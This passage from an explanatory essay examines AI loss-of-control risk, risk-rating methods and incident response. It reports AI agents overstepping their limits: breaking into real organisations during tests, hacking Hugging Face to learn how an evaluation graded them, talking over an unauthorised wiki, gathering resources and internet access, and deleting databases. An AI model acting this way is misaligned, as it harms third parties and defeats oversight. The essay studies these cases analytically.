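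The wrong network setting was an important cause in all four cases, but it cannot explain a separate incident in which testers deliberately connected the model to the internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of this British government test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

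### From a local loss to a catastrophic one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A Level 3 car crash does not meet this definition. The four break-ins don't meet it either, because the runs ended and Anthropic could change the test environment. People who call all of these events "loss of control" may therefore be discussing very different dangers.

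For an incident like the break-ins to become a catastrophe in this narrower sense, roughly six conditions would have to hold:

1. An AI system takes harmful actions that its operators did not intend.
2. It can reach important systems outside the place where it is supposed to work.
3. People do not notice, or do not understand what is happening, in time to stop it.
4. It keeps running after they try to stop it, for example by copying itself to computers they do not control.
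5. It continues on the harmful course for weeks or months, without giving up or accepting correction.
6. Its abilities, or those of many copies together, are greater than society's defences, so that people cannot regain control.

The Anthropic cases met the first three conditions but not the others, because each model stopped when its run ended and had no aim beyond capturing the flag.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate, although they were not supposed to. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) adds that groups of agents worked together to obtain resources and internet access, which is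 closer to the fourth condition than anything a single model did in Anthropic's tests. But it also reports that these groups were repeatedly wiped out and started again, so people could evidently still end them.

Many local failures together could also cause a widespread loss of control without meeting the last three conditions. For example, a false update could reach every robot of one make and kill many people. This would still differ from the catastrophic form if engineers could switch the robots off and repair them.

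*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for humans to lose control, which doesn't require any AI system to break out. Companies and governments replace people with AI one task at a time because it is cheaper or better. As the economy and the state stop depending on people's work and cooperation, people gradually lose their influence over both. Like the out-of-practice driver, society loses the ability to take back control. The six conditions would give no warning of this, since each step might be legal and even popular.

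### Whether the conditions depend on each other

Six conditions may make a catastrophe sound very unlikely. If each had a probability of 0.27 and they were independent, all six would hold with a probability of

0.27⁶ ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,600.

But one cause could make all of them more likely, as the shared server did in the example of the care robots. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is so capable that each condition has a probability of 0.9, and a 90% chance that it is less capable and each has a probability of 0.2. The average for any one condition is still 0.27, but the probability of all six is now

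0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.053,

or about 1 in 19. These figures are invented. They show that two people can agree about how likely each condition is and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred about the result.

Much of the disagreement is about whether such a common cause exists. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that it does. They work at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. In their view, AI will surpass human ability, and a system far beyond it would very probably pursue goals of its own, and the wrong ones. It would then be better than people at every later step, including hiding and resisting. As evidence that the change could be fast, they point to the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never beating professionals to never losing to them.

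The example of Go only partly supports this. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, whereas taking control of power plants or armies requires physical access and slow work, during which people can respond. However, the tests of 2026 refuted one easy objection, that an AI system would never break into a real company unless ordered to.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that an agent outside its operators' control is catastrophic in itself. They want to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. On this view, the sixth condition depends on how well society has prepared, so it does not follow from the others. They also observe that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, so people had time to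 respond.

That argument is fairly strong for dangers that grow gradually, but weaker if a later model is much better at concealment than its predecessor. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now consider defences against cyberattacks urgent.

They also think that extra investment in controlling agents from outside would achieve more than extra investment in alignment. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had listed both approaches in its interim report. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it distinguished limiting what an AI system can do, for example by restricting its network access, from shaping what it tries to do, for example through its goals and rewards. The break-ins give some support to each approach. Proper isolation would have prevented all four, but once it had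 failed, the only remaining safeguard was the model's own restraint.

Another disagreement is about whether AI systems that nearly always behave well could still cause a catastrophe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about later ones. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, suggests that the risk could exceed 10% even if AI systems do what people intend on the vast majority of tasks. At one serious failure per million tasks, a billion tasks a day would produce 1,000 failures a day, though unconnected failures would be a different problem from failures that all pushed in one direction. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to RohanS that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended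 goals.

Some sceptics think the debate is about the wrong danger. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more concerned about people who use AI under their control to oppress and kill others. The same article reports Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. No accident record supports this figure or a much lower one, so it is best read as a sign of how worried one well-informed person is.

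### Why the present risk may be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by the company's models was low. This was partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without getting caught, and partly because severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports the second claim with four arguments, each of which alone makes such undetected misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

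Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken at least two of the four arguments at once, because they rely on how current and earlier models have behaved in tests. The break-ins are a further reason for caution, since Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a risk of such serious misbehaviour.

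Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

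The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. Because the conclusion is unwelcome to the company, the right of veto probably did little to soften it.

If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, even if nobody makes a mistake. Safeguards and alignment would have to improve at least as fast to keep the risk from rising. In November, after a separate study with much greater access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models as low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could shorten the time left to prepare.

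## How likelihood and damage are rated, and how the ratings have held up

Anthropic and METR both described the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as "low", which can mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The ratings that ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 gave its 20 scenarios in 2016 are similarly vague because they have no unit or time period. The conference credited four members with particular help on the scenarios but did not explain how the ratings were chosen.

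### What the words left open

Suppose that an attacker takes over a given robot with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, independently of the others. For N robots over T years, the chance of at least one takeover is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(N × T).

| What "likelihood" refers to | Probability |
|---|---|
| One robot in one year | 0.01% |
| At least one of 1,000 robots in one year | 10% |
| At least one of 1,000 robots in ten years | 63% |
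| At least one of 100,000 robots in one year | Over 99.9% |

An owner could reasonably rate the likelihood of this danger as low while a ministry rates it as high. Damage is also ambiguous, since it could mean the harm from one incident or from all the incidents in a year.

ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 used the rating "uncertain" for at least two different situations. It gave that rating to both the likelihood and the damage of a service robot spreading false information about someone's health, where more data would help. It also gave it to the damage from a robot replica of a dead person, which depended on a value judgement that data could not settle.

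### How coarse scales can put risks in the wrong order

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed tables that combine frequency and severity ratings into a priority level. The conference did not combine its ratings this way, but a reader deciding which danger to tackle first probably will.

Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 and that each word covers a third of the scale. A danger with a likelihood of 0.34 and damage of 0.34 is medium on both scales. Its expected loss is

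0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12.

Another danger has a likelihood of 0.32 and damage of 0.95, so its labels are "low" and "large". Its expected loss is

0.32 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30.

The second danger is more than twice as serious, although many people would rank the "medium, medium" danger first. The conference's two loss-of-control scenarios have these same labels. The Level 3 car is medium on both scales, and the hijacked firmware has low likelihood and large damage. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls ranking a smaller risk above a larger one "risk inversion" and illustrates it with Cox's fuel-leak example.

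Replacing the words with scores does not help, because the ranking depends on whether high or low scores mean greater danger. If 3 is the worst score on each scale, the car gets 2 × 2 = 4 and the firmware gets 1 × 3 = 3, so the car comes first. If 1 is the worst score, the car still gets 4 and the firmware 3 × 1 = 3, but the lower product is now the more serious danger, so the firmware comes first. A review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), identified this dependence as a flaw and noted that both scoring directions are common.

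Under the same assumption of equal thirds, the 2016 labels alone show which of two scenarios has the higher expected loss in only 10 of 120 pairs, or about 8%. These 120 pairs come from the 16 scenarios, out of 20, that have a definite rating on both scales. All 10 pairs include the hacked cloud, the only scenario with the top rating on both scales. The 8% figure is close to Cox's general finding that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

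Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent dangers tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose each scale has two categories, divided at 0.5, and each danger's likelihood and damage add up to 0.75. The matrix gives low priority to a danger below 0.5 on both scales, and medium priority to a danger above 0.5 on one of them. A danger with a likelihood of 0.35 and damage of 0.40 gets low priority, with an expected loss of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.60 and damage of 0.15 gets medium priority, with an expected loss of 0.09. Every low-priority danger in this set has a higher expected loss than every medium-priority one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

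The 2016 ratings tend in this direction. Of the 16 scenarios with both ratings, all four rated unlikely are also rated as causing large damage, compared with one of the five rated highly likely. The labels deserve the least trust when they follow this pattern, although it does not prove that the order is wrong, because nobody knows the true values.

Another fault of verbal ratings is that one word can cover an enormous range. The 829 Waymo cars in San Francisco and the 8.5 million computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage could both count as "large". *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying mainly on verbal rankings, partly for this reason and partly because they can reverse the order of risks. It also reports that they are simpler, more transparent and need less data, so officials are more likely to use them in a crisis.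 Those are reasonable grounds for using them in a first discussion, or to separate obviously serious dangers from trivial ones. The conference wanted examples for discussion, so words were a defensible choice in 2016, but they would be a poor basis for dividing up a safety budget.

Even accurate numbers would not make a ranked list safe for that purpose. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that working down a list may not produce the best combination of measures if their uncertain effects are correlated. Suppose a robot company can afford two of three measures. A and B each have a 0.6 chance of preventing a separate €1 million loss, but both depend on the same alarm, so they work or fail together. C has an independent 0.5 chance of preventing another €1 million loss. A company working down a ranked list would choose A and B, which prevent €1.2 million on average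 but have a 40% chance of preventing nothing. A and C prevent €1.1 million on average and have a 20% chance of preventing nothing. A company that could not survive a year in which both measures failed should choose A and C.

Acting on the rating of an attack can also make that rating wrong, because attackers adapt to defences. If a company leaves its firmware poorly protected because hijacking it seems unlikely, a well-informed attacker will target the firmware.

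### What a vivid story does to a rating

A scenario needs detail to be useful, but each added detail makes it less likely. If an outage leads to a loss of control half the time, and a loss of control leads to an accident half the time, only a quarter of outages lead to an accident by that route. People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a bare event because the detailed story seems more natural.

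*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In one experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it also requires the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Expertise evidently did not protect the forecasters from this error, so it may not have protected the conference's members either.

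Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. However, Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. Students read about an invented disease and imagined having it. They thought themselves more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

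Scenarios could therefore make ratings too high or too low. Most people can easily picture a robot that obeys a hacker. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy is much harder to picture, and people who can't picture it may conclude that it is improbable. The interim report by ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 warned only about lay people overestimating risks that come easily to mind. It also noted that experts increasingly disagree in their assessments of risk, but the 2016 table gives one rating per cell and doesn't show whether the members disagreed.

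One precaution would be to have some analysts rate the likelihood of the event alone and others rate the likelihood of the full scenario. If the full scenario is rated more likely, its detail has probably misled some of the analysts.

The evidence for scenarios is better when the aim is to broaden people's thinking. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios, which is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow. In a 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, transport experts used scenarios to judge long-term investments. The scenarios did not consistently make the experts less confident, but after considering several, the experts tended to prefer more flexible investments. This supports using scenarios to prepare for a quick and flexible response, which was the conference's stated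 purpose, but not to estimate likelihood.

### Attempts at numbers

The nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks mentioned earlier show what a numerical rating involves. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the expected damage per year depends on four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

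Damage can be estimated in euros per year, which is more specific than a rating of "high". In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes €500,000 of damage, for a total of €2 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the total would be €6 million a year.

The researchers first used past cases and data on current threats to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. They then modeled each type of attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each can depend on the others. To estimate the effect of AI, they used a Delphi study, a structured survey in which experts give estimates, discuss their differences and estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts did this over two rounds, but only for one of the nine risk models.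 To get estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models in the role of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The total rose significantly further when the researchers assumed that AI could reliably do every task in the two hacking tests they used. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increase, but none was the largest contributor in every model.

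The margins of error were wide. Experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 1. They also differed more when assuming that AI could do harder tasks. The simulated experts mostly matched the human ones on probabilities, but they predicted less total risk. They were also less uncertain, which is only weak evidence of accuracy because they may share the same blind spots. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

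A simple calculation shows why the total is so uncertain. Suppose that each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, and about as likely to go either way, the product could be wrong by a factor of about

3^√4 = 9.

The estimate of €2 million then becomes a range from about €220,000 to €18 million. If one mistaken belief about AI skews all four factors in the same direction, the error could be 81-fold (3⁴), and the range would run from about €25,000 to €162 million.

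Experiments can narrow the estimates for some of these factors. The 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, for example, measured the probability of success per attempt under its own conditions, but not how many criminals will try or what they will gain.

Incident databases could supply some of the missing figures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, launched by the Partnership on AI in 2020, which collects reports of harm, largely from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists paid more attention. If use had tripled, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. As with Cyera's count of agent accidents, estimating the likelihood of harm from the database would require a count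 of uses. It would also require a fairly steady rate of reporting.

### The 2016 ratings beside later events

The table compares the eight functional scenarios and the traffic scenario with the closest later evidence. Each rating lists the stage, likelihood and damage, in that order.

| Scenario | 2016 rating | Closest evidence | Known damage | How the rating looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked robot | 1, high, medium | Strangers took over robot vacuum cleaners (2024); researchers found flaws in Unitree robots (2025) | Insults and loss of privacy at home | It has happened, but its frequency is unknown |
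| Hacked cloud behind robots | 2, high, large | Unitree said hackers had obtained a key to its robot dogs' cloud service (2025) | No reported injuries | The route is real; "large" is untested |
| Delay or outage | 1, high, medium | Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco (2025) | Hundreds of stalled cars; an ambulance 40 minutes late | Well supported, but damage can exceed "medium" |
| Unplanned links between modules | 2, low, large | AI controllers conflicted in mobile network tests (2024); AWS programs collided without AI (2025) | Slower service in the tests; hours of disruption at AWS | "Low" is doubtful for small cases; there is no clear large case with AI |
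| Poor interface | 1, high, small | No systematic record | Unknown | Too little evidence |
| Black box of several AI systems | 2, medium, large | Models seldom found the exact step at which agent teams had failed (2025) | None measured | Too little evidence |
| Hijacked firmware or false update | 1, low, large | SolarWinds' customers installed a malicious update (2020); no comparable robot case | None known from robots | Possible, but its rarity is unproven |
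| Level 3 car fails and driver cannot take over | 1 (2020s), medium, medium | Some drivers were slow to take over in simulators (2017, 2019) | No well-documented crash of this kind | Too little evidence |
| Self-driving cars paralyse traffic | 2, low, large | The San Francisco jam, which had another cause (2025) | The same as for the outage | The result has occurred, but not in the way described |

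Australia's ABC reported in 2024 that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities and shouted insults through their speakers. These attacks are better evidence for the first scenario than the Unitree flaws, which researchers only demonstrated.

The rating for outages has held up best. Outages are common, several have stopped services that depend on AI, and the San Francisco case involved real robots on city streets. The "medium" damage rating seems about right for one stranded robot but too low for a whole fleet.

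Timing is hard to check because the conference mostly gave stages instead of dates. The five first-stage scenarios have had ten years to occur. The other four depend on AI systems that work together, which became common only recently, so the lack of a major case is much weaker evidence against them.

Level 3 cars show how little evidence there can be even for a dated prediction. The first one approved for sale, a version of Honda's Legend, appeared in Japan in 2021, and Honda made only 100 for lease. Even if all 100 had run for three years without this kind of failure, the rule of thumb for successful tests would only show that the rate was below about 1 in 100 per car per year. At that limit, a million such cars could still have 10,000 failures a year.

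A single case is not much more informative about frequency. Suppose a type of accident has happened once in ten years. If such accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, that record is compatible, with 95% confidence, with anything from about one accident in 400 years to more than one every two years. Likelihood ratings of "low" and "high" would both fit. The case does prove that the accident can happen, which matters if somebody had called it impossible.

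The comparison also favours the conference because anyone who starts with a scenario and looks for a matching event is likely to find something, especially if the scenario is vague. "A robot behaves unexpectedly" would fit thousands of minor faults. The traffic scenario is specific enough to show that events in San Francisco matched the predicted jam but not the predicted cause.

Future ratings would be easier to check if they included a threshold, a place, a deadline and a probability. For example, an analyst could give a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, attackers will use one cloud service to move at least 100 robots in Japan without their owners' permission. Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score, which is

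(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The analyst would score 0.64 if the attack happened and 0.04 if it did not, and lower is better. One score means little, but the average over many forecasts would show whether the analyst's estimates deserve trust.

### Risks missing from the list

The 20 scenarios in the 2016 table omit some of the most notable later failures, such as an AI system deleting its owner's data while trying to help, obeying a command hidden in an email, or breaking into a real company because it believed it was in a test. The conference had categories that covered some of these, such as security and loss of control, but they were too broad to help anyone prepare for specific failures.

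ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 recorded this objection in its report. The members' opinions include a warning that listing risks could itself delay the response to unknown risks that are not on the list. Members also called for assessing the risks as a whole, as well as one by one, and for being able to change the response quickly. The conference's main answer was to keep adding scenarios and revising the existing ones as AI networking progressed.

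A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gives the objection some support. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with several major branches removed. The missing causes belonged under "other", so people should have assigned that branch about 47% of the failures, but they assigned it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also largely overlooked what was missing. The experiment measured estimates, not the speed of a response, but people who underestimate what a list omits have less reason to prepare for it.

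This does not mean that having no list would be better, because people would then have to remember every danger without help. It does mean that "other" needs its own estimate, and incident records offer a rough way to make one. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as

(number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

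If a company has recorded 50 incidents and 10 of them are the only example of their type, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next one will be of a type it has never seen. This estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it will probably be too low just after the company introduces a new kind of agent. It also doesn't reflect how much damage each type does.

Constant revision works well for dangers that first appear in a mild form. For instance, after the Replit agent deleted a database in July 2025, any company could have added that scenario to its list, nine months before the worse deletion at PocketOS. Revision fails if nobody is assigned to do it or if the first case is already a disaster. The members' call for flexible responses is more useful then, because staff can disconnect a robot or restore a backup before they know what went wrong.

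## From scenario to preparation: logging, stopping, disconnecting and restoring

For each of its 2016 scenarios, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 noted how to manage the risk and whom to inform. No single entry is a complete plan, but together they provide most of one. The hacking entries recommend keeping logs, and the false-update entry calls for disconnecting the robot from the network, stopping or restarting it, and then restoring it. The entries on network faults add finding the cause and, if necessary, repeating the integration tests. All five of these entries end with sharing information about the incident and explaining the response.

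Detection is missing from the table. It does appear in the conference's full report, where ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 listed it under security, between prevention and response.

### A false update to a fleet of delivery robots

A hypothetical company has 2,000 delivery robots that carry food, parcels and some medicines. At 10:00, attackers who have broken into its update server start sending out software that lets them steer the robots. Ten robots install it every minute. At 10:12, when 120 robots have the software, a monitoring program raises an alarm because robots are installing an update that nobody scheduled.

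| Step | Who decides | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Chief engineer, long before the attack | Which events to log, and where attackers cannot erase them |
| Detect | Security team | Which updates the company approved, and what each robot has installed |
| Cut off | Duty manager, without waiting for a director | What the robots do when they lose their connection, and what they are carrying |
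| Stop or restart | Duty manager | Where each robot is, and whether it still obeys |
| Restore | Chief engineer | Which software version is clean, and whether the attackers still have access |
| Find the cause | Investigators from outside the update team | How the attackers got in, and what else they could reach |
| Repeat the integration test | Chief engineer and partner companies | What has changed in the connected systems since the last test |
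| Tell those affected | Duty manager for warnings, a director for the full account | Who is near a robot, who is waiting for a delivery, and who else uses the same software |

Logging, the first step, has to be set up in advance. A robot with false software can also write a false log, so each robot should send its records to a separate server that the update system cannot change. Even a complete log has gaps, as the pharmacy's warning showed.

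The duty manager can cut off the network in three ways. Disconnecting the update server prevents new infections but leaves the attackers in control of 120 robots. The manager can also disconnect those 120, or the whole fleet if nobody is sure which robots are infected.

In the 2016 row, disconnecting comes before stopping. That order can be dangerous for a moving robot, because once disconnected it cannot receive a command to stop. It has to brake by itself when it loses the signal, and the attackers may have removed that function. A separate circuit that no update can change would solve this by cutting power to the motors. In its 2017 guidelines, the Conference toward AI Network Society recommended additional control devices of this kind, such as automatic brakes, and limits on the energy of moving parts. The company has to put these protections in place before an attack.

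A restart helps when a program has frozen, but here the robot would load the same false software again, and the restart could erase traces of the attack from its memory.

Suppose technicians have to visit each infected robot to reinstall the old software, and the whole team can repair 40 robots an hour. Repairing the 120 robots takes three hours, while repairing the full fleet would take 50 hours. Each minute of delay in disconnecting the update server adds ten infected robots, which take another 15 minutes to repair.

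The steps also overlap. If the technicians reconnect the robots before anyone knows how the attackers got in, the robots may install the false update again, so investigators need at least a partial answer first. The company should then test a few robots together with the map, payment and door systems they use, and reconnect the others in stages. This test will not find every harmful combination, but it can catch a repair that has broken an existing connection.

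The 2016 table puts communication in its own column, so it does not show when communication should happen. Some of it cannot wait until the end. Police and pedestrians need a warning within minutes, and so do other companies that use the same update server. Patients whose medicine will be late need to know while they can still get it elsewhere. The company can explain the cause and its plan for improvement later, once it knows them.

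### What is lost by disconnecting

The false-update row includes a secondary risk that comes partly from the remedy. It may be hard to find a substitute for the robot until it works again. An operator does more harm by switching off a service when more people rely on it.

A simple rule shows how this affects the decision. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that switching off would prevent, and C the cost of switching off. Switching off is worthwhile on average if

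p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose stopping the whole fleet for three hours costs €30,000 and would prevent €3 million of harm in a real attack. The manager should then stop the fleet if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If hospitals depend on the robots for urgent medicines, stopping them might cost €600,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. Attackers could do about as much harm by driving robots into people in either case, since the robots are no heavier or faster.

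If the monitoring program gives one false alarm a month and detects a real attack once in ten years, only 1 alarm in 121 is real, or about 0.8%. That is too low to justify stopping even the fleet that carries food. But disconnecting the update server for an hour might cost only €500, so the manager should do that at the first alarm and use the time to inspect a few robots. If one of them contains unknown software, p rises sharply and stopping the fleet becomes the right choice.

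An operator can also prepare by making it cheaper to switch the system off. If couriers on call can take over the urgent deliveries and reduce the cost from €600,000 to €60,000, the threshold falls from 20% to 2%. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 made a similar proposal for the scenario of paralysed traffic: people should prepare for manual operation and know the procedure in advance. Such preparations tend to lapse, because a company that has not needed its couriers for three years will be tempted to stop paying them.

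Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and eight other government bodies gave similar advice to operators of critical infrastructure in an alert of 18 May 2026, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について*. Drawing on guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, they stressed that operators should be able to deliberately cut outside connections and still provide their service. They also advised operators to have and practise plans for repairing important systems while these are still isolated.

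Telecommunications companies face a harder version of the problem, because other services need their networks to recover. 日本時事新聞's *通信のサイバー防御、総務省が論点整理案 楽天モバイル・LINEヤフーは制度化を要望* (2026) reports on a panel that Japan's communications ministry has convened on this subject. In November, the panel's secretariat proposed comparing how well a temporary suspension would limit an attack with how much it would disrupt daily life and the economy. It wanted to define carefully when a company may suspend a service, how much of it, and what the company must tell the public. LY Corporation (LINEヤフー), which runs the messaging service LINE, asked for rules that let companies themselves decide on a "defensive stoppage".

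A related working group of four legal scholars and one engineer is considering whether carriers may block access to websites to prevent cyberattacks. Blocking conflicts with the secrecy of communications because a carrier has to check where its customers' traffic is going. 日本時事新聞 reports that at the group's first meeting, on 20 November, the secretariat suggested that the criminal-law principle of necessity might sometimes permit blocking. Under Japan's Penal Code, this principle excuses an unavoidable act to avert a present danger if the act does no more harm than it prevents. This test resembles comparing H with C, but a 1% suspicion would probably not count as a present danger. A carrier that waits for legal certainty may therefore act later than it should according to the calculation.

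Disconnecting on a global scale could do more harm than many of the dangers it is meant to stop. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examined ways to stop an AI system if it escaped human control and spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet and using a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. Both would do enormous damage, and neither would be certain to work.

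### What exercises can show

A written plan may fail for ordinary reasons, such as an out-of-date phone number. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to respond work through an invented incident together, while organisers give them new information step by step.

At an early AI workshop at Arizona State University in 2017, attacking teams developed worst-case scenarios and defending teams looked for answers. TechCentral reports that the organisers mainly hoped to raise awareness and combine ideas from different fields. John Launchbury of DARPA hoped for concrete results, such as agreements on rules for cyberwar and automated weapons. The organisers also considered holding later workshops on only one or two scenarios, which would better test a particular plan.

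CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents in 2024. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated attack on an AI system. In September, participants dealt with a simulated incident at a financial company. CISA used the lessons in a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and governments can voluntarily share information about such incidents. The guide is useful because the evidence of an AI incident can be split among a model developer, a cloud company and a customer. However, it is little evidence of whether the participants would have stopped a real attack.

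RAND's crisis games deal with higher-level decisions. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, participants play senior US national security officials after a large cyberattack on infrastructure. At first, they do not know whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting by itself is responsible. Players' responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. The researchers concluded that governments need better ways to investigate such attacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure and plans made in advance.

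The robot company would face the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. It can disconnect its update server without knowing who the attackers are, but it cannot tell the police whether to expect a ransom demand or an attack on a particular person. A plan should therefore separate the steps staff can take immediately from those that depend on knowing the cause.

Exercises are better at exposing a bad plan than at confirming a good one. One session is enough to discover that only one engineer can disconnect the update server and that this engineer can't be reached. If Waymo and San Francisco's dispatchers had rehearsed a blackout, they might have found out beforehand how long emergency staff could be left waiting for an answer. But a team that succeeds on a weekday morning, when everybody expects an emergency, could still fail at three o'clock on a Sunday, so an unannounced drill is a harder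 test.

An exercise also gives no evidence of how likely its scenario is, because the organisers decided that it would happen. Players who spend a day fighting an imaginary AI system may overestimate the danger afterwards, for the same reason that vivid stories can distort ratings.

### From draft principles to guidelines

Sanae Takaichi handed out eight draft principles for AI development at the G7 ministers' meeting in April 2016, covering transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The robot scenarios came out two months later, so they cannot be the origin of the controllability principle, though they may have influenced its details. In its June report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 listed matters to examine under controllability, including emergency stops, limits on an AI system's network access, and who should have the right to control it.

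The successor conference consulted the public twice while drafting the guidelines. According to 総務省, the first consultation, on the main issues, ended in January 2017. The second, on the draft report, ran from 14 June to 7 July.

The final text of July 2017 has nine principles, because the Conference toward AI Network Society added one on collaboration between systems. In its comments on controllability, the conference listed monitoring, warnings, shutdown, disconnection from networks and repair, nearly the same steps as in the false-update row. Either people or "other trustworthy AI systems" may carry out these steps.

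The wording had become weaker, however. The aim in 2016 was to ensure controllability, but in 2017 developers were only to "pay attention" to it and to check whether the countermeasures worked as far as the technology allowed. The conference explained that AI was still developing and that aiming for regulation would not be appropriate.

The guidelines also exclude development in closed spaces, such as laboratories and sufficiently secure sandboxes. This exclusion was meant to protect academic freedom, but the break-ins during Anthropic's supposedly closed tests show that it has a weakness.

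Because AI systems can change during use, developers alone cannot keep them safe. According to its 2022 report, *Further Promotion of "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Implementation of AI in Society"*, the Conference toward AI Network Society published draft principles for the use of AI in July 2018 and full utilisation guidelines in August 2019. By 2022, the conference was reviewing both sets of guidelines because many newer ones had appeared in Japan and abroad.

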